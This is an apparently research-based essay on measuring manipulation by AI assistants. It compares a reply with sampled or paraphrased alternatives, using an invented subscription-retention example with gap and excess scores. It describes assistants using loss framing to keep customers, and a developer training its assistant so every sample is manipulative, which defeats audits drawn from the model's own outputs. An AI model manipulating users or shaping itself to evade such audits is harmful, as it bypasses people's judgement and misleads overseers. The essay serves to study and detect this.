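# Sampling and paraphrasing language model replies to judge whether one of them is manipulative

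## Why calling a reply manipulative can depend on what else could have been said

Manipulation is influence that gets a person to believe or do something by bypassing their judgement. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers reasons and leaves the person to weigh them, and from coercion, which takes away the person's other options. The distinction now matters in practice to developers of language models, the programs behind AI chat assistants, because people ask these assistants about money, health and politics. A language model writes a reply one fragment of text at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and one is picked.

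Some researchers judge a reply by its contents. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. With that definition, a judge can count manipulative cues in a transcript without asking what else the model might have written. The Google DeepMind team also ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants to measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, with a control group that read static information cards. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict these changes, so counting cues is not enough to judge a reply's effect on the reader.

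Other definitions are comparative. Someone using one judges the actual reply against the alternative set, which is the set of replies the speaker could have given in the same situation. For example, a doctor who hopes a patient will agree to an operation can say that 90 in 100 patients survive it or that 10 in 100 die. Both statements are true, and neither looks like a trick on its own. But if the doctor knows that more patients agree after hearing the first, choosing it begins to look like steering, because the doctor could have said the second instead.

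### Choosing from a catalogue

The comparative idea is easiest to follow in recommender systems, the software that decides which videos, news items or products to show a user. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, treat such a system as an agent whose reward depends on what the user does. The agent picks an action *a* from a set *A* of available actions while its surroundings, which include the user, are in state *s*. For each action it adds up the value of the states that might follow, weighted by their probability:

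EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′)

It then takes the action with the highest total. The set must contain at least two actions, since otherwise there is no decision to model. In the running example, the value is clicks, and the actions are items in a catalogue along with ways of ordering and presenting them.

The user in this model has bounded rationality, an idea from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. People have limited information, memory and time, so they rely on shortcuts that mostly serve them well. A program that has learned those shortcuts can lead people to choices they would not make on reflection. It can do this without any theory of why it works, because a click shows only that the user clicked. Burr and colleagues sort the resulting influence into coercion, deception, trading (an offer that benefits both sides) and nudging (an appeal to biases and heuristics). Manipulation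 is not one of their categories, though a nudge that works against the user's interests comes closest.

To judge that a shortcut led someone astray, one needs an idea of what they would have done without it. The usual method is to imagine an idealised reader who has the same information and goals as the real one but not the same limits of attention and reasoning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user prefers either comedy or drama, and a recommender can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The real user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference. The hypothetical user is not tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches. The real user therefore watches everything from a recommender that always serves the preference and everything from one that always serves addictive content, so one cannot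 tell the two recommenders apart from the viewing figures. The hypothetical user, however, watches everything from the first and nothing from the second.

Economists draw a related contrast. Much of the game theory of persuasion assumes that receivers are rational, but *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) points out that human receivers depart from rationality in systematic ways. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models one such departure by defining framing as a message that may shift the receiver's belief in a non-Bayesian way, meaning that the shift doesn't follow the rules of probability for learning from evidence.

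Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, turned the comparison into a measurement. They worked with simulated users, and began by showing each user every document alone. The probability of a click at that stage serves as the user's initial preference, because no neighbouring item and no viewing history could have coloured it. The documents with the highest scores are the user's favourites. For any page of results the researchers then computed two quantities: the click-through rate C, and the share F of clicks that land on favourites. They compared both with the values for "unbiased" orderings of the same items, in which the items run from most to least likely to draw a click. Writing U for the unbiased ordering and D for the page under test, their Manipulation Score is

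exp( max[(F_U − F_D) / (F_U + F_D), 0] + max[(C_D − C_U) / (C_D + C_U), 0] )

A score of 1 means that the page draws no more clicks than an unbiased ordering and sends at least as large a share of them to favourites.

One synthetic case shows why the other possible orderings matter. A traveller chooses between a fast, expensive option, which is the favourite, and a slow, cheap one. A third option is both slower and more expensive than the cheap one, so hardly anyone should want it. When the cheap option and this decoy are at the top of the page, total clicks rise but the favourite's share falls, because the cheap option looks good next to something plainly worse. Every item is real and accurately described, so any fault lies in the ordering, and it can be seen only by comparing that ordering with another of the same three items.

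In an experiment based on search data, each page held five items, which can be arranged in 120 orders. That is few enough for a program to try them all and keep the one with the most clicks. The unbiased ordering had a click-through rate of 19.6%, and 83.8% of its clicks went to favourites. The click-maximising ordering had a click-through rate of 23.2%, but only 55.0% of its clicks went to favourites, and its score was 1.38. Three ranking algorithms trained on an even mix of pages from the two strategies fell in between, with scores of 1.12 to 1.15. The users and their favourites were simulated, but the set of alternatives was complete because it included every possible ordering.

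### Intention and blame also need a reference set

Zhu and colleagues set intent aside because, they argue, the user is equally harmed with or without it. Many people would instead say that a manipulator has to be trying to bring something about. Even if intent is required, the judgment still depends on the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if the agent would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome. To specify what acting differently could mean, their definition includes a reference set of alternative actions. An agent intends to affect a group of outcomes by an action if, once those outcomes are fixed at the values the action would give them, some action in the reference set becomes at least as good for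 the agent. The group must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet this condition.

Their example of a man choosing a job shows how much depends on the set of alternatives. Earning $1,000 is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, while having to work subtracts 1. The first job pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7. The second pays the same and pleases his parents, for a total of 6, so he takes the first.

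When that choice is compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If he could count on both benefits anyway, staying at home would be worth 8 and he would do that, but neither benefit alone would be enough to keep him there. When the choice is compared with the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because if he could count on her admiration anyway, the second job would be worth 9 and he would switch. His act and desires are the same in both cases, but the verdict about his intention changes with the reference set.

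Similarly, an assistant may reply to a customer, rather than stay silent, both to inform them and to retain them. But if another reply would have been just as informative, then of those two aims, only retaining the customer can explain why the assistant chose this one.

The same authors define blameworthiness by comparing the agent's action with each alternative the agent had. For each alternative, they take the amount by which the actual action made the bad outcome more likely, counting a negative amount as zero. They discount this amount if the alternative would have burdened the agent more, and the degree of blameworthiness is the largest result. The discount accounts for cases such as that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob for Tom's death.

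Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that a free choice of reference set could look ad hoc. They suggest principled candidates: doing nothing, doing what everyone expects, or doing what society considers moral. They also accept that people may disagree about the right model. I think this is the central difficulty for any comparative verdict, and better measurement does not remove it.

Ward and colleagues keep a reference set in their main definition of intention, but they fix a flaw in the earlier definition, which could count an agent as intending outcomes it had no power to influence. They also offer a behavioural test that needs no reference set. Under this test, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat.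 When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. By this test, one outcome GPT-4 intended was getting an ambulance to the user.

The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Even when the test works, it helps show what a system is trying to achieve, but not whether a particular reply bypassed the reader's judgement.

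### Definitions that turn on something else

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The axes differ in how much they depend on comparing a reply with the other replies that could have been given.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. An analyst looks for this incentive in the training setup, by tracing whether the system's decisions can affect its reward through the user's behaviour. This assumes that the system could act in more than one way, but it does not require comparing particular replies. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Judging it does not require considering alternatives, but it is hard to measure because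 asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes.

The formal definitions of intent that Carroll and colleagues review require that the system could have done something else. On one account of harm that they discuss, an action harms a person if the person would have been better off on balance without it, so judging harm requires a baseline. For a recommender, the baseline might be random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform. For a chat assistant, it might be silence or a plainer answer. One baseline is enough to judge harm this way, whereas comparing a reply with the whole set of alternatives requires many.

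Carroll and colleagues also object that Zhu's team conflates manipulation with influence by treating any significant change in preference as manipulation. Preferences can also change for good reasons, as when a news recommender keeps people informed. The objection applies most strongly to a second metric in the Zhu study, which measures how far a user's list of favourites drifts over time. It applies less to the page score, which compares orderings of the same items. The page score has a related weakness, though, because extra clicks alone raise it above 1, even if the favourites keep their share.

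### A worked example with three replies

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks an assistant whether to keep a subscription, and the assistant's operator wants the user to keep it. The assistant could send any of three replies, all of which give the same facts about price, use and cancellation. The one it sends opens with what the user stands to lose, and 62% of the real readers who see it keep the subscription. The other two replies would have led 45% and 36% to keep it. An idealised reader would keep it 30% of the time after any of the three, because the facts are the same and the subscription suits about three readers in ten.

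Two simple formulas put the comparative idea into numbers. They illustrate the definitions and are not a published proposal. The gap score of a reply is how much more often real readers do what the speaker wants than an idealised reader would after the same reply:

gap(r) = P(real reader keeps | r) − P(idealised reader keeps | r)

The excess of a reply is its gap score minus the lowest gap score in the alternative set:

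excess(r) = gap(r) − min gap(r′), over all r′ in the alternative set

| Reply | Real readers who keep it | Idealised reader | Gap score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reply | 62% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Second reply | 45% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Third reply | 36% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Subtracting the idealised reader's figure means that a reply isn't penalised for giving good information. Suppose another reply mentioned a real discount, so that an idealised reader would keep the subscription 50% of the time and real readers 58%. More people would keep it than after the second reply, but the gap score would be only 0.08. Subtracting the lowest gap score allows for people who keep subscriptions out of inertia, whatever anyone tells them. It would be odd to hold the speaker responsible for a gap that every available reply would leave.

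The idealised reader's figure is the same throughout, so the excess of 0.26 is also the difference between 62% and 36%. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would assign the actual reply this degree of blameworthiness for the user keeping the subscription, if keeping it counts as the bad outcome and all three replies are equally burdensome for the speaker.

The excess depends on which replies are in the set. Removing the third reply lowers it to 0.17, although the actual reply and its readers are the same. Adding a reply with a gap score of 0.02 raises it to 0.30. A reply that frightened readers into cancelling could have a gap score below zero, and including it would then raise the excess of every other reply, though nobody would consider it the honest alternative. The formula also doesn't include intent, so an assistant that produced the 62% reply by chance gets the same 0.26 as one that chose it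 for its effect. No figure in the table marks the point at which a reply becomes manipulative, so deciding that requires a standard from law or philosophy.

### Why nobody can list the replies

Three replies fit in a table, and 120 orderings fit in a computer's memory. The replies open to a language model fit in neither. A model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, out of a fixed vocabulary. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), vocabularies commonly run from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred thousand, and a word takes about 1.25 tokens, so 100 tokens make a short paragraph of some 80 words. With 50,000 tokens to choose from at each of 100 positions, the number of possible strings is

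50,000^100 ≈ 10^470

The assumed vocabulary size is modest. Among the models listed in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss has one of 201,088. Using the gpt-oss vocabulary would bring the number of possible replies to about 10^530. Calculating blameworthiness takes longer as the number of available actions grows, so a full calculation is feasible when the choice is whether to pull a lever, but not when there are this many possible replies.

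Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so the count overstates the problem. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimate how many continuations a model is realistically likely to produce. Their branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave as much uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities, averaged over the length of the text. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant cuts this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. On a story-writing task, one such model had a branching factor of 2.17, which gives roughly 4 × 10^33 effective continuations over 100 tokens. Even if the factor were 1.2 throughout, there would be about 80 million, and scoring each one properly requires finding out how it affects readers.

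A list of the likely replies would show what the model tends to say, but not everything it could have said. An assistant trained to retain customers might almost never give the plain answer that a disinterested adviser would, and that answer may be the most important one to compare its reply with.

Researchers therefore have to settle for a finite set of candidate replies. They sample the model many times, paraphrase a reply while trying to keep its meaning the same, or search for the most persuasive reply. Few studies have built such sets to judge manipulation. Most of the evidence on how well these sets work comes from persuasion experiments, computational linguistics and the theory of picking the best of several samples.

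## Sampling replies from a language model

The simplest way to get a finite set of candidate replies is to ask the model the same question many times. The model, prompt and decoding settings determine the probability of each possible reply, and these probabilities form the sampling distribution. Fifty replies give a rough picture of this distribution. Whether they also show what the speaker could have said depends on choices the researcher makes before and after sampling.

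### The procedure

The researcher first fixes the context, which is everything the model is given before it replies. This includes the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions written by the company that runs the assistant. In the subscription example, the system prompt might tell the assistant to retain customers. If the researcher leaves that instruction in, most samples will try to retain the customer, and the comparison shows whether the actual reply was unusually pushy for an assistant told to do so. Removing the instruction shows what the same model would tell a user without it.

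In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) deliberately varied the context they gave the model. They were studying why speakers choose the words they do, not manipulation. They took sentences from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, cut each one off after its main verb and had OpenAI's GPT-4o complete it. The model received only the start of the sentence in one condition, the previous speaker's remark as well in another, and the whole conversation, up to 1,000 tokens, in a third. The completions form a goal-agnostic set, meaning that they come from the context alone and can differ in what they say.

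To learn what a particular assistant tends to say, one has to sample the same version of it that wrote the actual reply. Companies update their models, so Utting and colleagues recorded which version of GPT-4o they had used. They prompted it for a natural completion, as in a phone call, and included one worked example.

The decoding settings determine how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Temperature, written *T*, sharpens or flattens them. If the model gives token *i* the probability p_i, the program draws it with probability

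p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T), summed over all tokens j

Suppose the next word after "You should" is "keep" with probability 0.6, "consider" with 0.3 and "cancel" with 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Nucleus sampling instead keeps only the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, only "keep" and "consider" remain, so no sample will contain "You should cancel". This hardly matters for most uses of a language model, but the discarded reply may be the one needed for comparison when judging whether a reply is manipulative.

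Outsiders cannot always choose these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature or nucleus threshold a user sends, so a researcher could report a setting that had no effect. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. But a user-compiled table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting both settings when its reasoning mode is off. Fixed settings do little harm to a study of how the assistant behaves in ordinary use, since its users get the same settings, but they prevent an auditor from raising the temperature to look for rarer replies.

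The researcher then draws *n* replies and usually removes duplicates. Removing them doesn't change the lowest gap score, so it doesn't change any reply's excess, but it does affect averages and ranks. For example, if 80 of 100 draws are the same loss-framed message and the other 20 all differ, that message is the assistant's normal answer, but after duplicates are removed it is only one of 21 candidates. The actual reply also belongs in the set, because otherwise its excess could be negative.

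Filtering comes last and can remove more data than expected. Utting and colleagues began with 221,616 utterances and had 1,342 left after cleaning the transcripts and selecting complete statements and questions of 10 to 30 words. They then dropped every context for which GPT-4o failed to write ten paraphrases, sometimes because it replied that it did not understand, which left 309. Finally, they discarded about half of the 12,360 generated continuations so that the rest would match the human ones in length and in how evenly they spread information. That last step made no real difference to their results. A study of manipulation could not assume that filtering would have so little effect, because a model may refuse most often in the conversations about money or health that matter most.

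### Where the method comes from

Sampling whole utterances as alternatives began as a way to measure how predictable an utterance is. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the words. A known defect of surprisal is that different wordings of one message split the message's probability. "It starts at eight" and "the film begins at 8" each get only a share, so each has a higher surprisal than the message they express.

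Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023), in *Information Value*, avoided this by measuring how far an utterance is from the things a speaker might plausibly have said instead. For an utterance *y* in a context *x*, with A_x as the set of sampled alternatives, they define

I(y | x) = d(y, A_x)

where *d* is a distance. They tried three kinds: the share of word sequences that two utterances do not have in common, the same share for sequences of parts of speech, and a semantic distance between numerical representations of their meaning. Since each utterance has a distance to every alternative, they summarised these either by the mean or by the distance to the nearest one.

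The models, GPT-2, DialoGPT, GPT-Neo and OPT, were small by today's standards. The researchers drew 1.3 million utterances with 11 sampling strategies. One was plain sampling, two used temperatures of 0.75 and 1.25, and four used nucleus thresholds from 0.8 to 0.95. The other four used locally typical sampling, which favours tokens about as surprising as the next one would be on average under the model's predictions. Each set held between 10 and 100 alternatives.

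Semantic distance was tested against people's judgements of how plausible a turn in a conversation was. Raters had seen ten Switchboard dialogues, each followed by either its true next turn or one of nine turns picked at random from the corpus, and had scored each turn from 1 to 5. Semantic distance correlated with these scores at −0.70, so people tended to find turns less plausible the further they were from the sampled alternatives. The best surprisal measure reached −0.51. Both figures are the best of many variants tried on the same 100 items. Across models and sampling strategies, the correlation for semantic distance ranged from about −0.4 to −0.7. Larger sets of alternatives helped slightly, with diminishing returns, and the choice of sampling strategy had no significant effect.

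Decoding settings may still matter for judging manipulation. Nine of the ten turns offered for each dialogue came from elsewhere in the corpus, so many were probably off topic, and almost any sensible sample shows roughly what the topic is. The replies to the subscription question are all on topic and differ in emphasis, so knowing the topic doesn't help tell them apart.

A change in temperature can also alter a manipulation verdict, a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reply is manipulative, without altering the correlation that Giulianelli and colleagues used. The correlation depends only on the order of the items, so it would stay the same if a new temperature added 0.1 to every distance. A verdict also depends on the size of the excess. Suppose the third subscription reply turns up once in 100 draws at a temperature of 1 and almost never at 0.75. The sample at 0.75 will probably miss it,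 which lowers the excess of the actual reply from 0.26 to 0.17. The remaining replies keep their order because the excess of each falls by the same 0.09, but the actual reply is now below a threshold of 0.2 and would no longer be judged manipulative.

A later paper, *Incremental Alternative Sampling as a Lens into the Temporal and Representational Resolution* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It extends the method to single words and tests it against reading times, brain responses and judgements of predictability. Different measures required different versions of the model, which varied in how far ahead they predicted and how they represented the alternatives. If settings do not carry over between measures of comprehension, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to measures of influence.

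### How many alternatives researchers sample now

Most recent work of this kind comes from computational pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. Many of its models follow the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works out what a speaker meant by asking why the speaker chose this utterance over others. In one common form, the probability that a speaker who wants to convey meaning *m* in context *c* chooses utterance *u* is

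P(u | m, c) ∝ L(m | u, c)^α · P(u | c)

Here L is how likely a literal-minded listener is to recover the meaning, α is how strongly the speaker cares about the listener recovering it, and P(u | c) is how common the utterance is in that context. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the alternatives gives a probability, which therefore depends on which alternatives are in the set.

*(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) used 50 alternative utterances per context to interpret irony. In one scenario, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in the entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The researchers gave a language model the story up to the opening quotation mark and sampled at temperature 1 until it closed the quotation. Many of the alternatives plainly stated what the teacher meant, such as "Her scores were well below average." Many of the 50 had much the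 same content, and the speaker model spread its probability over them instead of concentrating it on one. The researchers suggest generating alternatives separately for each possible meaning, which would give a more varied set.

They also tried treating all 50 alternatives as equally common instead of using the language model's probabilities. This did not reduce the listener's accuracy and may have improved it slightly, so the probabilities added nothing useful, at least in that task.

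More alternatives can still help. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) compared speaker models that used 10 alternatives with ones that used 32, and measured success by whether another language model could guess the intended value. The larger set gave better results for the best model of each family. The comparison tested only two sizes, so it does not show where the gains stop.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used far fewer samples in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*. One of their studies looks at sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests something more unusual than "Black Bart killed the sheriff". They asked GPT-3.5 for three concise, natural ways to describe each situation a speaker might have in mind, requesting all three in a single prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The three expressions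 are not independent draws, because the model writes the second with the first already in its context. This makes repetition less likely, but it also means that how often an expression appears no longer indicates its probability.

Unlike most work in the area, this study checked the alternatives against human writing. For ten of the stories, 34 people rated how natural the model's proposals were on a scale from 0 to 100, alongside two sentences by the researchers, one meant to fit the situation and one meant not to. Overall, the proposals scored about the same as the fitting sentences and roughly 24 points higher than the unfitting ones. In the unusual situations, however, people rated the supposedly unfitting sentence as highly as the proposals, so the researchers' own idea of a good alternative was also an imperfect standard. The ratings show that a language model can supply expressions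 that people find natural, but not that three of them cover the choices a speaker had. The model in the study only had to determine whether a simpler expression existed. Calculating an excess requires the reply with the lowest gap score, which may not be among the first three sampled.

### What a sample represents

To say that a reply was "available" to an assistant can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different sample.

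A reply that seems manipulative may be typical of the assistant or a rare exception. Sampling the deployed model with its own system prompt and settings directly measures how often it gives such replies.

It can also mean that the model would have given the reply under another prompt. An operator who asks for retention could have asked for neutral advice instead, and the model would probably have given it. If so, the comparison reflects the operator's choice of instructions more than the assistant's choice of words.

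A third interpretation is that the samples approximate what a listener expects to hear. Utting and colleagues treat their goal-agnostic completions this way because the listener does not yet know what the speaker is trying to convey. This interpretation has the best empirical support, since distance from sampled alternatives predicted which turns people found plausible. But the dialogue models in that experiment had received extra training on the same kind of conversation that the raters judged. A company's retention assistant has no comparable link to its customers' expectations. Some customers may expect a sales pitch and discount it, while others may expect neutral information, and samples from the assistant don't show which a given customer expects.

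Finally, a reply can be available in the sense that a decent adviser in the assistant's position would have given it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly suggested that the reference set could be what society considers moral. One can ask a model to answer as a disinterested friend, but the reply will reflect that model's version of such a friend. As a check, a few human advisers could write replies to the same question, much as Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their proposals with sentences of their own.

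People who object to a manipulative reply usually have this last meaning in mind, and the sampling distribution is least informative about it. A reply can be improbable and still be easy to give. One reason is that a model may be quite likely to give a plain answer that it could phrase in a thousand ways, even though each wording is rare. The more serious reason is that developers shape the probabilities. Suppose a company trains its assistant on customer retention until all 50 sampled replies open with what the user stands to lose and have gap scores between 0.29 and 0.33. The actual reply, which scores 0.32, now has an excess of 0.03, down from 0.26 against the original three replies, though it affects readers as strongly as before. The company has improved its result by training the assistant not to give the honest alternative. A test that takes alternatives only from the assistant's own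 distribution therefore favors the companies that train their assistants to manipulate most consistently.

A reply's high probability does not by itself make it morally better. A model may often produce flattery, boilerplate or confident mistakes, and their frequency does not make them a fair standard for judging its other replies.

### Which candidates belong in the comparison

Taking alternatives from a wider source brings in replies that nobody would want as a standard. The pragmatics studies can mostly accept whatever sounds natural in context, but a comparison meant to reveal manipulation needs admissibility rules that state which candidates count. At a minimum, it seems that a candidate must answer the question and be true.

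Two more candidates in the subscription example, again with invented figures, show what happens otherwise. One is evasive and tells the user only that the decision is personal. An idealised reader, who now has no facts to go on, keeps the subscription 40% of the time, and real readers keep it 41% of the time. The other falsely states that the price will double next month. After reading it, the idealised reader keeps the subscription 10% of the time, and real readers, who are alarmed, keep it 5% of the time.

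| Candidate | Real readers who keep it | Idealised reader | Gap score | Answers the question | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reply | 62% | 30% | 0.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Second reply | 45% | 30% | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Third reply | 36% | 30% | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| Evasive reply | 41% | 40% | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| False reply | 5% | 10% | −0.05 | Yes | No |

The two bad candidates have the lowest gap scores. The evasive reply gives readers nothing to misjudge, so real and idealised readers behave almost alike. The false reply does well because the idealised reader has the same information as the real one, including the lie. A gap score measures how badly people handle the information they are given, so it cannot detect that the information is wrong.

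With no rules, the lowest score is −0.05 and the actual reply has an excess of 0.37. Requiring replies to be true removes the false one and lowers the excess to 0.31. Also requiring them to answer the question removes the evasive one and returns the excess to the original 0.26. The company might then argue for a further rule that its assistant's replies must mention the benefits of subscribing before anything else. If the third reply fails that test and the second passes, the excess drops to 0.17. Because the same message, with the same effect on the same readers, can get four different excess scores, researchers should settle the rules before they see any gap scores and publish the results with and without each rule.

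The two basic rules, that a candidate must answer the question and be true, need care. "I don't know enough about how you use it" may be the most honest answer an assistant can give, but a crude test for answering the question would reject it along with the evasions. Truth is too weak a requirement, because a true candidate can still leave out the cancellation fee. The rules also apply to the actual reply. If that reply is false, the user can complain about it without comparing it with others.

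Applying the rules to hundreds of samples usually means using another model as the checker, which adds its own errors. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one sentence had to be true given another, and it was right on 82% of the test items. If a sample contains five false replies and the checker catches each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, it catches all five only 37% of the time. A single missed false reply can set the sample's lowest gap score. The same model also made the opposite error in a separate task, where it judged whether a speaker's answer was relevant, well supported and suitably informative. It reported violations of almost every such principle, while people reported far fewer. A newer model would probably do better on both tasks, but someone still has to check its decisions by hand, starting with the candidates that have the lowest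 scores.

Stricter rules also require more draws. If a share *q* of the model's replies is admissible, collecting *m* of them takes about *m/q* draws, so 50 admissible replies require 1,000 draws when only one in 20 passes. The strictest rule would require every candidate to convey exactly the same facts as the actual reply. Freely sampled replies seldom meet that condition, so it is more efficient to write such candidates by paraphrasing the actual reply.

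## Paraphrasing a reply while keeping its meaning

Freely sampled replies differ in both content and wording, so when one influences readers more than another, either difference could be the reason. Paraphrasing keeps the content the same and changes only the wording.

Wording alone can matter a good deal. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1978 field experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people asked to use a photocopier. When they said only that they had five pages, 60% of their requests succeeded. When they added "because I need to make copies", which gave no new information, 93% succeeded.

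### The argument from invariance

For the subscription example, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Replies A and B give the reader the same information.
2. An idealised reader decides on information and goals alone, and so keeps the subscription equally often after A and after B.
3. Researchers show A to some real readers and B to others, at random, so the two groups differ only by chance in their goals and circumstances.
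4. Clearly more of the readers who saw A keep the subscription.

Real readers must then have responded to the wording, which an idealised reader would have ignored. In decision theory, description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

The argument is useful in practice because researchers rarely know how often an idealised reader would keep the subscription. The 26-point difference between the actual reply (62%) and the third reply (36%) does not depend on that rate, as long as the rate is the same after both replies.

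That 26-point difference shows only that at least one of the two replies leaves real readers 13 points or more from the figure for an idealised reader. It does not show which reply misled readers. If an idealised reader would keep the subscription 62% of the time, the actual reply would be faultless and the other would be discouraging customers from keeping it.

### Two kinds of alternative set

The telephone study by Utting and colleagues shows how to build a set of paraphrases and how much changes when one does. Besides the goal-agnostic sets of free completions, they built goal-directed sets, which also fix what the speaker is trying to convey. With *c* for the start of the sentence, *a* for a continuation and *g* for the speaker's goal, the two kinds of draw are:

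goal-agnostic: a ~ p(a | c)

goal-directed: a ~ p(a | c, g)

One of their examples is the sentence "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy", cut off after "confirmed". The goal-agnostic set of continuations includes "that the meeting has been rescheduled", and the goal-directed set includes "that we were completely irrational" and "we were wildly off the mark".

An ordinary language model has no separate input for a goal, so the researchers used paraphrasing to approximate one. They gave GPT-4o the speaker's whole sentence, and it wrote ten different paraphrases at once, all starting with the same words up to the verb. GPT-4o then judged whether each continuation was a paraphrase of the original, and the researchers dropped the paraphrases that failed. A free completion that meant the same as the original counted in both sets. For each of the 309 contexts, they began with ten paraphrases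 and 30 free completions, ten for each of the three amounts of conversation shown to GPT-4o.

They tested whether speakers choose the most predictable continuation by calculating the surprisal of each one with GPT-2, a small older model whose predictions match human reading behaviour well, and counting how often the speaker's own words had the lowest surprisal in the set.

| | Goal-directed set | Goal-agnostic set |
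|---|---|---|
| Speaker's wording is the most predictable | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| Expected by chance | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| The same, with all generated continuations kept | 47.6% | 10.7% |
| Expected by chance | 9.3% | 3.3% |

The chance figures differ because the sets differ in size. A random pick comes first one time in six among six continuations, and one time in 14 among 14. Even after adjusting for this, the speaker's wording did better among paraphrases, coming first 3.2 times as often as expected by chance, compared with 2.1 times among free completions.

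Another of their measures gave opposite results for paraphrases and free completions. They calculated how evenly each continuation spreads its information from word to word, and compared the speaker's continuation with each alternative separately. For the same sentences, speakers' own continuations tended to spread information more evenly than the paraphrases but less evenly than the free completions.

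The same thing would happen in a manipulation study. A reply could be pushier than all of its paraphrases and still be milder than most of the assistant's freely sampled replies, because those replies use threats or flattery that it lacks. Both rankings would be correct, since the ranking among paraphrases reflects how the assistant worded its message, while the ranking among free samples also reflects which message it chose. A high rank therefore means little unless the reader knows which set the reply was compared with.

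The procedure may explain part of the result for paraphrases. The speaker had often already used the most natural wording, so having to find ten others would push GPT-4o towards less usual ones. Paraphrases of an assistant's reply could be slightly laboured for the same reason, and readers might respond to the awkward wording.

### Checking that the meaning survived

The argument from invariance fails if the paraphrases differ in meaning, and models sometimes change the facts when they paraphrase. Utting and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to keep each sentence factually the same. Yet the example in their prompt paraphrases "The cat jumped over the dog" with versions in which the dog is a husky, wags its tail or dozes. In a reply about a subscription, added details like these could give an idealised reader a reason to decide differently.

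This is why the check by a judge matters. People reviewed 400 of GPT-4o's classifications and found all but five correct (98.75%). The researchers had first tried models trained to recognise entailment, meaning that if one sentence is true the other must be too, but these were right only about 85% of the time. If errors are independent, all ten classifications in a set would be correct 88% of the time with GPT-4o and 20% of the time with the entailment models.

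Two replies can also pass as paraphrases without carrying the same information. Utting and colleagues accept that their goal-directed alternatives vary in evaluative strength; for example, "seriously flawed" is milder than "absolutely crazy". That variation is fine for studying how people choose words in conversation, but in advice, strength and certainty are part of the content. "You will lose your saved playlists" and "you may lose your saved playlists" would pass many paraphrase checks, yet an idealised reader who values the playlists should treat them differently. Checking only whether the first sentence entails the second would also miss the difference, since whatever will happen may happen, so entailment has to be checked in both directions.

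A stricter procedure would start by listing all the information in the actual reply: the price, how often the user has logged in, the cancellation date, and how certain the assistant is of each. A checker would then confirm that every paraphrase includes each item with the same figure and the same certainty, and adds nothing. This takes more work than asking whether two texts mean the same thing, but a person can verify the result line by line.

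### Cancelling the side effects of rewriting

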